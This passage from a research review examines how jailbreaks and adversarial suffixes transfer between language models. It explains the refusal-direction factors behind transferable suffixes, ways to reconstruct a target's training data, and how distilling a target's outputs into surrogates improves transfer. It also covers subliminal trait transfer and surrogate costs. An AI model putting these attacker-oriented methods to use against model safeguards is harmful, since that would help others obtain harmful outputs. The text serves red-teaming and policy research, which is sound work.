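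Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found even narrower transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text, searching for images that would make a model answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on others, even when two models shared the same language model or image-processing component.

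Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer in only two situations, both involving models that were nearly copies of each other. In one, the models had the same pretrained parts and starting weights, and differed slightly in the data used to train them to handle images. In the other, they were snapshots of one model at different points in its training.

The image results show how important nearly identical weights can be, but they probably underestimate how well a written jailbreak would transfer. These models turn an image into lists of numbers and process them alongside the encodings of words. The attacks that Gupta and colleagues made from such lists mostly failed to transfer too.

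The comparisons in this section keep different things the same:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to larger Qwen3 models (Hofer and colleagues) | Corpus, tokenizer, much of the post-training | Size and trained weights | Partial transfer |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat to Llama-2-13B-Chat and back (Meade and colleagues) | Corpus, tokenizer, type of safety training | Size and trained weights | No reliable transfer, but the attacks were weak |
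| Llama-2-7B-Chat and Saferpaca-7B as targets (Meade and colleagues) | Pretraining run | Post-training | Almost no transfer to the first, much more to the second |
| Released chat models to their fine-tuned versions (Tan and colleagues) | Pretraining run and original safety training | Extra fine-tuning | Better transfer than from unrelated models |
| Nearly identical image-and-text models (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Pretrained parts and starting weights | A little training data, or the length of training | Partial transfer |

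None of the first four changed only the pretraining corpus. The last does include a small change in the data, and even that was enough to make transfer incomplete.

### Strong suffixes and weakly refused requests

Attacks may also transfer because of their own properties. Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work on requests and models it wasn't made for. For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other requests too.

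Their three main factors are based on a model's refusal direction, *v*, which is its average encoding of harmful requests minus its average encoding of harmless ones. If *a* is the encoding of a request alone and *a*′ is its encoding with a suffix added, the factors are:

- Refusal connectivity, *a* · *v*, which measures how strongly the request alone points in the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*, which measures how far the suffix moves the encoding away from refusal.
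- Orthogonal shift, which measures how far the suffix moves the encoding in directions unrelated to refusal.

For example, suppose the refusal direction is a unit vector along the horizontal axis. A request has the encoding (6, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (2, 4). The refusal connectivity is 6, the suffix push is 4, and the orthogonal shift is 3.

Ball and colleagues estimated how each factor affected the odds that a suffix would work on a new request to the same model. Suffix push had the most consistent effect. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 1B and by about 37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes were less likely to work on requests with higher refusal connectivity on three of the four models, with no clear effect on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift made success more likely on two models and less likely on the other two. Similarity in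 meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was made for had very little effect.

There is also some evidence that push causes success. Searching for suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate, though only from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

The evidence for transfer between models is more limited. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair from different developers, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, perhaps because only stronger suffixes can break Llama, the more resistant model. From Llama to Qwen, suffixes with a larger push again succeeded more often. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that the researchers found no significant effects.

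If this account is right, an attacker might gain more from finding a strong suffix on a resistant model than from finding a surrogate trained on the target's data. But Ball and colleagues didn't vary the data, so their results don't show how much shared data would help. A suffix's push also depends on the model. Chang and colleagues found that the same prompt can push two models by different amounts even if they have the same data recipe and safety training.

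## How closely can an outsider reconstruct an undisclosed training corpus?

An attacker who wants to train a surrogate on the target's data must first find out what those data are, and developers of commercial models rarely disclose this. Outsiders can gain a fair amount of coarse knowledge about a corpus, meaning its languages, its sources and the share of each, but very little exact knowledge of which documents it contains.

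### Public corpora as stand-ins

The cheapest approach is to assume that the target model was trained mostly on the public web and substitute a public corpus. Common Crawl and collections based on it, such as C4, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, are free to download.

Commercial developers also use Common Crawl. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists one large public dataset, Common Crawl. Meta reported that 67% of the training data for its first Llama model came from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Mixture Inference*. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, a page that promotes a company's private AI systems, cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 had trained on Common Crawl.

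Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that all major providers pretrain on more or less the same corpus, namely everything publicly available. This is an opinion, since nobody outside the companies can compare the corpora.

The overlap between two corpora from the same archive depends on how the developers filter it. Suppose two developers start with the same billion pages and each keeps 10%. If their filters select pages independently, only about 10% of the pages in one corpus will also be in the other. If both filters rank pages the same way, the overlap will be almost complete. An outsider who doesn't know the target's filter can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Developers may also choose different months of the archive. GPT-3's web pages came from 41 monthly crawls, according to Heffernan, while C4's came from one.

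Chang and colleagues' comparison with OLMo 2 1B suggests that a stand-in corpus helps only a little, since models trained on OLMo 2 1B's main data source resembled that model only slightly more than the other models did. If a target's corpus were an unusual selection from a larger source, like the most educational 3% of DCLM-Baseline, an outsider could identify the source correctly and still train a poor surrogate.

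### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including post-training. Providers must list their large public datasets, describe their other sources, and name the web domains in the top 10% by amount of scraped content. They must also name any model on the market whose outputs they trained on.

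The template requires only coarse information, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. For each type of data, such as text or images, they choose one of three broad size ranges. They can describe many private datasets in general terms.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five of the required summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that four of the five passed. Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, and Microsoft's Phi failed.

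On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then, many more summaries had been published. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that still hadn't published detailed summaries.

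OpenAI's descriptions of its public datasets would not help an attacker much. The *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and the *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* contain the same sentence about Common Crawl as the GPT-6 Astra summary, with only the model's name changed. All three describe the other public datasets only by type, such as reference materials and source code. An outsider can't tell from these passages whether the public data changed between the three models.

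xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 puts the model in the largest size range for text, images, audio and video, and reports using all six categories of source in the template. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, finds that the answers about sources do distinguish one provider from another, but that the size ranges often group very different models together. The AI Accountability Lab also noticed that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. If the lawsuits are right about what the companies used, an outsider who relied on the summaries would miss some important sources.

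A full list of top domains would be more useful than a yes or no for each category. Open Future expects such lists to be nearly identical across providers. But a domain name doesn't show which of a site's pages remained after filtering, or how much weight they had in the training mix.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is no more exact. It requires 12 kinds of information, including the datasets' sources or owners and collection dates (Mondaq, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*). But a general range is enough for the number of data points. The law also doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI is challenging the law in court.

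### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

Companies often publish tokenizers even for closed models, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate from a tokenizer what kinds of text the developer trained it on.

Most language models use tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding. The developer takes a large sample of text, splits it into single bytes (one per letter in English), and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. The most frequent pair becomes a new token. The developer then counts again and merges the next pair, repeating this until the vocabulary is large enough. The finished tokenizer contains these merges in order, so anyone who has it knows which pair was most common at each step.

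As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer used only English prose and Python code. Three pairs occur this often per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 10 | 40 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| "(" and ")" | 2 | 32 |

Let *e* be the share of English. If the first merge is the two spaces, they must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

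10*e* + 40(1 − *e*) ≥ 30*e* + 5(1 − *e*),

so *e* is at most 0.64. If the second merge is "th", it must have been at least as common as "()":

30*e* + 5(1 − *e*) ≥ 2*e* + 32(1 − *e*),

so *e* is at least 0.49. Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 49% and 64%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands.

In general, if α*ᵢ* is the share of category *i* and *c*(*i*, *p*) is how often pair *p* occurs in a sample of that category, then a step that merges pair *m* gives the condition

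Σ α*ᵢ* *c*(*i*, *m*) ≥ Σ α*ᵢ* *c*(*i*, *p*) for every other pair *p*.

The outsider's samples never exactly match the developer's text, so no set of shares may satisfy all the conditions. The researchers therefore look for the shares with the smallest total violation of those conditions.

They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error, calculated from their squared errors, was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guesses. Kinds of text that share a vocabulary are harder to separate, and the typical error was about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The estimates also got worse when the samples came from a different source than the training data. The typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points when the researchers used Wikipedia articles to analyse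 tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer probably faces a similar mismatch, but estimates with this error are still accurate enough for coarse knowledge.

Applied to real tokenizers, the method gave estimates of 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o.

The larger problem is that a developer can train the tokenizer on different text than the model was trained on. Meta reported that the first Llama's training data was 82% web pages and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books from the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate collection with many more books.

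Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer has 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and 27,744 new ones, so most of it reflects OpenAI's choice of text. OLMo and Pythia reuse the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX. That tokenizer was trained on a text collection called the Pile, so anyone who estimated OLMo's corpus from its tokenizer would get a description of the Pile.

### Traces in the weights

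OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* adds little to the model card's brief description of the training data, except that the text is mostly English. But the weights are public, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 blog post, looks for traces of the data in them.

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. If a token never occurs in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinking, so the numbers in its embedding should end up small. Unusually large numbers might suggest that the token occurred often. One author concluded, partly on this basis, that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

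One reader objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The argument about unused tokens also depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay, and on whether the model uses the same weights to read and produce tokens. GPT-5's weights are closed, so inferences about it from gpt-oss's embeddings are even less certain. Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only some phrases, and an attacker couldn't work out from them which pages OpenAI used or how many.

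### Testing for single documents

Membership inference means testing whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The simplest tests use the probability that the model gives to the text, since a model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it. But some text is easy to predict anyway, and one document among billions changes a model very little. According to Hayase and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that many of these tests did hardly better than guessing when the developer had removed duplicates from the corpus, as most do.

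Stronger tests compare the target with many reference models that the tester trains, some with the document in question and some without it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest, LiRA, to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The test did better than guessing, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random document from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

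To see what 0.7 would mean for an attacker, suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate documents were in the target's corpus. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 10% of the documents outside the corpus will accept 29% of those in it. The attacker ends up with 29 documents from the corpus and 90 from outside it, so about a quarter of the selection is right, compared with a tenth if the attacker had chosen at random.

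The strong test is also an odd way to prepare a transfer attack, because it works best when the reference models resemble the target, and an attacker who has trained dozens of such models can already use them as surrogates.

### Testing for whole datasets

An outsider may only want to know whether the developer used a particular collection, such as one newspaper's archive. This is easier to determine because weak evidence from single documents adds up. Suppose a test has an AUC of only 0.52, which is nearly useless for one document. With the same bell curves as before, documents from the training data score 0.07 standard deviations higher on average than other documents. If the outsider compares 10,000 documents from the collection with 10,000 that the developer can't have used, the difference between the two averages varies by chance by about 0.014 standard deviations. The real difference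 is five times as large, so it would be easy to detect.

The second group is hard to find because it has to resemble the first in every way except that the model hasn't trained on it. Articles published after the model's release cover different events and mention new names, so they may be harder to predict for that reason alone. A newspaper could use articles that it wrote at the same time as the first group and never published, but an attacker generally has nothing comparable.

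A positive result makes it likely that the developer used at least part of the collection, but doesn't show which part.

### Extracting memorised text

The most direct evidence comes from models that repeat their training text word for word. Heffernan cites a January 2026 study in which a commercial chatbot reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost exactly, without a jailbreak. A model that can do this with a long text was almost certainly trained on it.

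But the method covers very little of a corpus. The book has roughly 100,000 tokens, so it would make up about one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in the corpus, so the extracted passages are a poor sample of the rest. The outsider also can't tell whether the developer had a copy of the book or only many web pages that quoted it.

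Better extraction couldn't recover everything either. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about 144 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token. The weights of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, around a three-hundredth of the size of the text, so they can't store most of it word for word.

### Finding substitutes for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to find replacements for them using a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

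If θ₀ is the list of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list afterwards, then θ₁ − θ₀ is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. Let *g*(*x*) be the change that one training step on document *x* would make to the original weights. The researchers search a large public collection for a set of documents *B* that makes

Σ *g*(*x*) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the documents in *B*,

as large as possible. In other words, they want documents that would together push the original model toward the fine-tuned one. They add documents one at a time and take account of those already chosen, because otherwise they would get a thousand near-copies of the same document.

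In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 examples to sort texts into categories. They then chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a new model on the result. None of the Wikipedia passages came from the real training data. The new models were right this often:

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real training data |
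|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The chosen passages were good substitutes for the news articles but hardly resembled them. On a measure of the distance between two datasets, they scored 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate test, replacing recovered data with real examples reduced the distance to 0.685. The method found text that has a similar effect on a model, rather than the text the developer used.

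That might be enough for an attacker, since a surrogate only has to behave like the target. The method also concerns fine-tuning, where models learn most of their refusal behavior. But Morris and colleagues tested it on classifying texts and predicting web documents, not on safety examples. They also didn't measure whether attacks transferred, and two models that classify news equally well can still be vulnerable to different attacks.

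The method also needs the target's weights, as does the analysis of embeddings, so neither works on a closed target, where an attacker most needs a surrogate.

### What a surrogate costs

Once an attacker has chosen the data, pretraining costs the same whether they are the documents in the undisclosed corpus or only similar ones. The first row of this table is one of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs. The other rows are scaled up from it, since computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. All costs assume $2 per GPU-hour.

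| Surrogate | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 745 | $1,500 |
| Same size and data as Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 104,000 | $210,000 |
| Same size and data as Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 1.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Same size and data as Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 8.6 million | $17 million |

These are rough estimates for a single successful run, without post-training, staff or failed attempts.

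An attacker who knows exactly which documents were in the corpus still has to obtain them. Public web pages are available, at least in archived form, but a company may also have trained on licensed archives or its own users' conversations, and an outsider can know that such a collection exists without having a copy.

Rough knowledge of the target's training data may be enough for an attacker to avoid pretraining a model. OLMo 2 1B and the DataDecide models are free to download, and their developers have published the training data. An attacker who thinks the target learned mostly from ordinary web pages can start from one of these models and pay only for post-training.

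A researcher could test whether better knowledge of a target's corpus strengthens attacks by training surrogates on increasingly accurate reconstructions of it and measuring how often attacks transfer from each. The studies described here each did only part of this. Morris and colleagues varied how much of the real data was in the collection they searched, but measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. Chang and colleagues measured jailbreaks, but worked from known recipes rather than reconstructions. They found only a small benefit from sharing the target's exact recipe, which suggests that more accurate reconstructions of pretraining data would improve transfer only slightly.

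### Does publishing training data help attackers?

Companies mostly defend secrecy on commercial grounds. Mondaq's article on the California law reports that developers regard how they select and process data as a trade secret, and fear that competitors could use detailed disclosures to copy their training strategies. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies also want to avoid legal liability for using other people's work.

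Open Future replies that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the large companies use the same data. That doesn't fully answer the companies, which can use the same sources but filter and mix them differently. But the EU template leaves out the exact mix, so it already protects much of what they want to keep secret. Blankvoort and colleagues add that small teams, including those behind Apertus and Hugging Face's open model SmolLM, have published good summaries, and they see no reason why rich companies couldn't do the same.

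Security is another argument for keeping training data secret. Hayase and colleagues note that estimates of a data mixture could help attackers decide which kinds of document to test for membership in the training set, but could also help outside auditors find languages or sources that a developer has neglected. The case for hiding a pretraining corpus to prevent transfer attacks looks weak, because attackers can already download similar corpora and models trained on them, and knowing the exact training data seems to add little.

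The case for hiding safety data is stronger, because it can have more influence than pretraining on which prompts work, and because it shows attackers which jailbreaks to avoid. But researchers need it too, to exclude prompts the model was trained on from their tests. Someone who tests a closed model on a public list of jailbreaks can't do this, and may mistake a model that has memorised the list for one that is hard to break.

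## Does training a surrogate on the target's outputs do more than sharing its corpus?

An attacker who can't get a chatbot's training data can usually still ask it questions and train a surrogate on the answers. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The idea that distillation could explain why attacks transfer goes back to Zou, Wang and colleagues' 2023 suffix study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

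### Suffixes from a model trained on ChatGPT's answers

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna, an open chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The suffixes worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs might be the reason.

Their own results support this less clearly than one might expect. These are the success rates on 388 harmful requests:

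| Suffix prepared on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna (better of two suffixes) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco (one suffix) | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |

Google's PaLM-2 looks almost as vulnerable to the Vicuna suffixes as OpenAI's models. But the researchers drew eight answers from PaLM-2 for each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the GPT and Claude models got one try. If each try had the same chance *p* of working on every request, independently of the others, then

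1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.317,

so *p* is about 4.7%. If the suffix instead always worked on some requests and never on the rest, a single try would also have succeeded 31.7% of the time. The true single-try rate lies somewhere in between. Near the bottom of that range, PaLM-2 would resemble Claude 1 and the suggestion about ChatGPT would look good. Near the top, it would look bad.

The results for Claude 1 are harder to reconcile with the suggestion. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate from 2.6% to 37.6%, although Guanaco's developers had trained it on conversations that volunteers wrote, not on Claude's answers. So a surrogate doesn't need a company's outputs to produce a suffix that works on that company's model. (This is one suffix, and suffixes vary a lot, so the size of the jump may be partly luck.)

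Zou and colleagues also compared suffixes from surrogates with different training. Suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the best average success rate against a set of closed models. But an average over several companies' models can't show whether a surrogate is especially good against its own teacher. Suppose a surrogate trained on ChatGPT's answers breaks GPT models 40% of the time and Claude 10%, and one trained on Claude's answers breaks them 50% and 20% of the time. The second surrogate is ten points better on both targets, so its attacks are stronger in general, and learning from Claude gives it no extra advantage against Claude. If its rates were 30% and 25% instead, each surrogate would be the better one against its own teacher, as we would expect if training on a target's outputs helped against that target in particular.

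Even that comparison would depend on when the search stops. In one run, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, while the suffix kept improving on the surrogates. One surrogate could therefore look better than another just because the researchers stopped its search closer to the point where transfer peaked.

### What answers can reveal that a corpus can't

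In theory, training on the target's outputs should help. In the earlier example with two-feature spam filters, an attacker with the whole training set couldn't tell whether the target had weights (1, 3) or (3, 1). But if the attacker can have the target score a message at (1, 0) and the score is 3, the weights must be (3, 1), and a surrogate with those weights is as good as the target itself for crafting attacks.

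The target's outputs depend on its particular training run, so they can give an attacker information that the corpus doesn't. But they only help if the attacker queries the target on inputs that the possible filters score differently. All of these filters give a typical junk message at (1, 1) a score of 4, so even a million such queries wouldn't help the attacker work out which filter is the target.

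Studies of imitation from before chatbots found that the inputs sent to the target didn't have to come from its training data. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent sentences to three commercial translation services and trained their own models on the translations. On BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with human ones, their models came within 0.6 points of the services. In simulations, imitation also worked when the copy's architecture differed from the original's or when the inputs came from different text. The researchers then used the copies to find inputs that made the real services mistranslate or drop content. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied text classifiers built on BERT and used the copies to prepare attacks on the originals.

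These cases favour the attacker. Every output from a translation service shows the behaviour that the attacker wants to disrupt. A chatbot's answer to a question about cooking gives no direct information about which jailbreaks it would refuse, and an attacker who asks about jailbreaks directly may lose the account. Angell (2026) mentioned in a talk that AI companies had emailed some researchers to ask what they were doing.

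### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether training a surrogate on only the target's harmless answers is enough to strengthen transfer attacks. They reasoned that it might be, because jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents text in general. If so, models with similar representations should have similar flaws, and an attacker could make a surrogate's representations more like the target's without asking the target anything harmful. The version accepted at ICLR has a bolder title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

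The experiment started with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts (33 kinds of jailbreak applied to 313 harmful requests) ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was, so a useless answer scored low even if the model hadn't refused. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest.

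To compare two models, the researchers borrowed a measure from Huh and colleagues' work on convergence. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal encoding at the end of each prompt, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the *k* other prompts with the closest encodings, with *k* set to 100. If *G* is the set of all such links from a prompt to a neighbour in one model, and *G*′ is the set in the other, their similarity is

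*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has.

As an example, take five prompts and only the single nearest neighbour of each:

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about rain | Poem about snow | Poem about snow | Yes |
| Poem about snow | Poem about rain | Soup recipe | No |
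| Soup recipe | Poem about snow | Sorting a list in Python | No |
| Sorting a list in Python | Fixing a Python loop | Fixing a Python loop | Yes |
| Fixing a Python loop | Sorting a list in Python | Sorting a list in Python | Yes |

Each model has five links, and three are common to both, so there are 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different links and the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The measure ignores the distances. Rotating one model's encodings wouldn't change it either, which is useful because separate training runs can learn much the same mechanism in rotated coordinates, as Chang and colleagues found for refusal.

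If two models share a fraction *s* of each prompt's neighbours, the formula gives a similarity of *m* = *s*/(2 − *s*). A similarity of 0.28 therefore means that about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, compared with about one by chance.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model, the surrogate, predicted whether it would work on the other, the target. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a jailbreak that works on the target is stronger on the surrogate than one that fails on the target. They calculated it with each model as the surrogate and averaged the two results. A surrogate with a high AUC ranks jailbreaks well, even if few of them work on the target.

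No pair with high similarity had a low AUC, but pairs with low similarity varied widely, and some transferred well. Angell called the relationship a "loose correlation" in the talk. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so similarity among closely related models may account for part of the trend.

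Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families. Angell suggested this may be because related models have the same training data or learn from one another. The correlation as a whole therefore can't separate these causes any better than comparisons within a family can.

A listener at the talk also objected that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model after it would encode harmless prompts in almost the same way, yet only the first would answer harmful requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that a correlation is more impressive when the measure uses only harmless prompts. I think both are right. Similarity on harmless text can't be sufficient for transfer, but it can still be informative across models that have all had serious safety training. The transfer failures that Meade and colleagues found between differently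 post-trained versions of one Llama model also suggest that such similarity isn't sufficient.

The ICLR version adds that persona-style jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a role, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by changing its letters or encoding. It takes this as evidence that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of individual models. Some ciphers may fail to transfer for the simpler reason that the target can't decode the message, and so can't give a harmful answer to it, however similar its representations are to those of a model that can decode it.

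Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal encodings mostly failed to transfer between language models, but could transfer between models that accept images if the models' encodings were sufficiently aligned. Written jailbreaks may need much less alignment, because they don't act on the encodings directly.

### Training on harmless answers

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity. They trained three students on answers from teachers in other families:

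| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

The teachers answered 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which they took from the students themselves. These were there to keep the student's safety training intact, since fine-tuning on harmless answers alone can destroy it. No student saw a teacher's response to a harmful request. (Angell gave figures about ten times smaller in the talk, so it is unclear how many answers are needed.)

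For the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training, and similarity then levelled off. These changes are large, because few of the original pairs had a similarity above 0.5.

Transfer also improved. From the fixed list of 10,329 prompts, the researchers selected those that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose for all three pairs as training went on. It also rose for suffixes they optimised on the student before and after distillation. Angell described the improvement for suffixes as marginal in the smallest models and roughly 50% or more in the larger ones, relative to the original student. Three pairs aren't enough to show that size was the reason,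 particularly since each pair also had a different teacher.

The teacher doesn't change during the experiment, so each fixed prompt works on it exactly as well as before, and only the selection of prompts changes. In Angell's example, a well-known role-play jailbreak worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too.

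Suppose that 1,000 prompts are strong on the student before distillation. Three hundred use this role-play and score 0 on the teacher, and the other 700 average 0.40, so the overall average is 0.28. If distillation makes the student refuse the role-play, those 300 prompts no longer count as strong and the average rises to 0.40, although no prompt has become more effective on the teacher. The student is still a better surrogate for an attacker, because it now rules out prompts that fail on the teacher. But the 2025 paper makes a different claim, that the prompts themselves become more effective on the teacher.

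The optimised suffixes are better evidence that distillation improves the attacks themselves, because the search produces new text for the new student. But the researchers counted only suffixes that reached a certain strength on the student. If distillation made the student harder to break, the suffixes that still reached that threshold would tend to be strong, and Ball and colleagues' results suggest that strong suffixes may transfer better to any model. To rule this out, one would have to train the same student on a third model's answers and see whether attacks on the teacher improved just as much.

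Distillation improved transfer, but the transfer curves didn't closely follow the curves for similarity, the proposed cause. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. That is reasonable, but distillation could also improve transfer through something other than similarity. The introduction of the 2025 version said that the induced similarity "causally improves" transfer, while its abstract described the effect only as an increase. The ICLR abstract says that distillation "systematically increases" transfer, which is closer to what the experiment shows.

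Distillation within the Llama 3 family had almost no effect on similarity. The researchers expected this, because small models in a family have often already learned from larger ones or from the same data. They also suggest that a model's capacity limits how closely it can match another. The result suggests that the target's outputs and its corpus may partly substitute for each other, so that training on outputs adds little once two models share an origin. But it concerns only similarity, and a surrogate might still learn which jailbreaks the target refuses without visibly changing how it groups harmless prompts.

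### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The role-play example resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate text seemingly unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, but mainly when it started from the same base model as the teacher.

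A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For an input *x*, let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

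η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by the direction of the teacher's change:

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, whatever *x* is about, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher. Training on lists of numbers changes the same weights that produce the preference for owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, so the two *J*s no longer combine into a square and the result can have either sign.

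How much passes on in practice is less certain. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that the earlier evidence was qualitative and nobody had systematically measured the size of the effect. To measure it, they steered the behaviour of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with varying strength and trained students on harmless data only.

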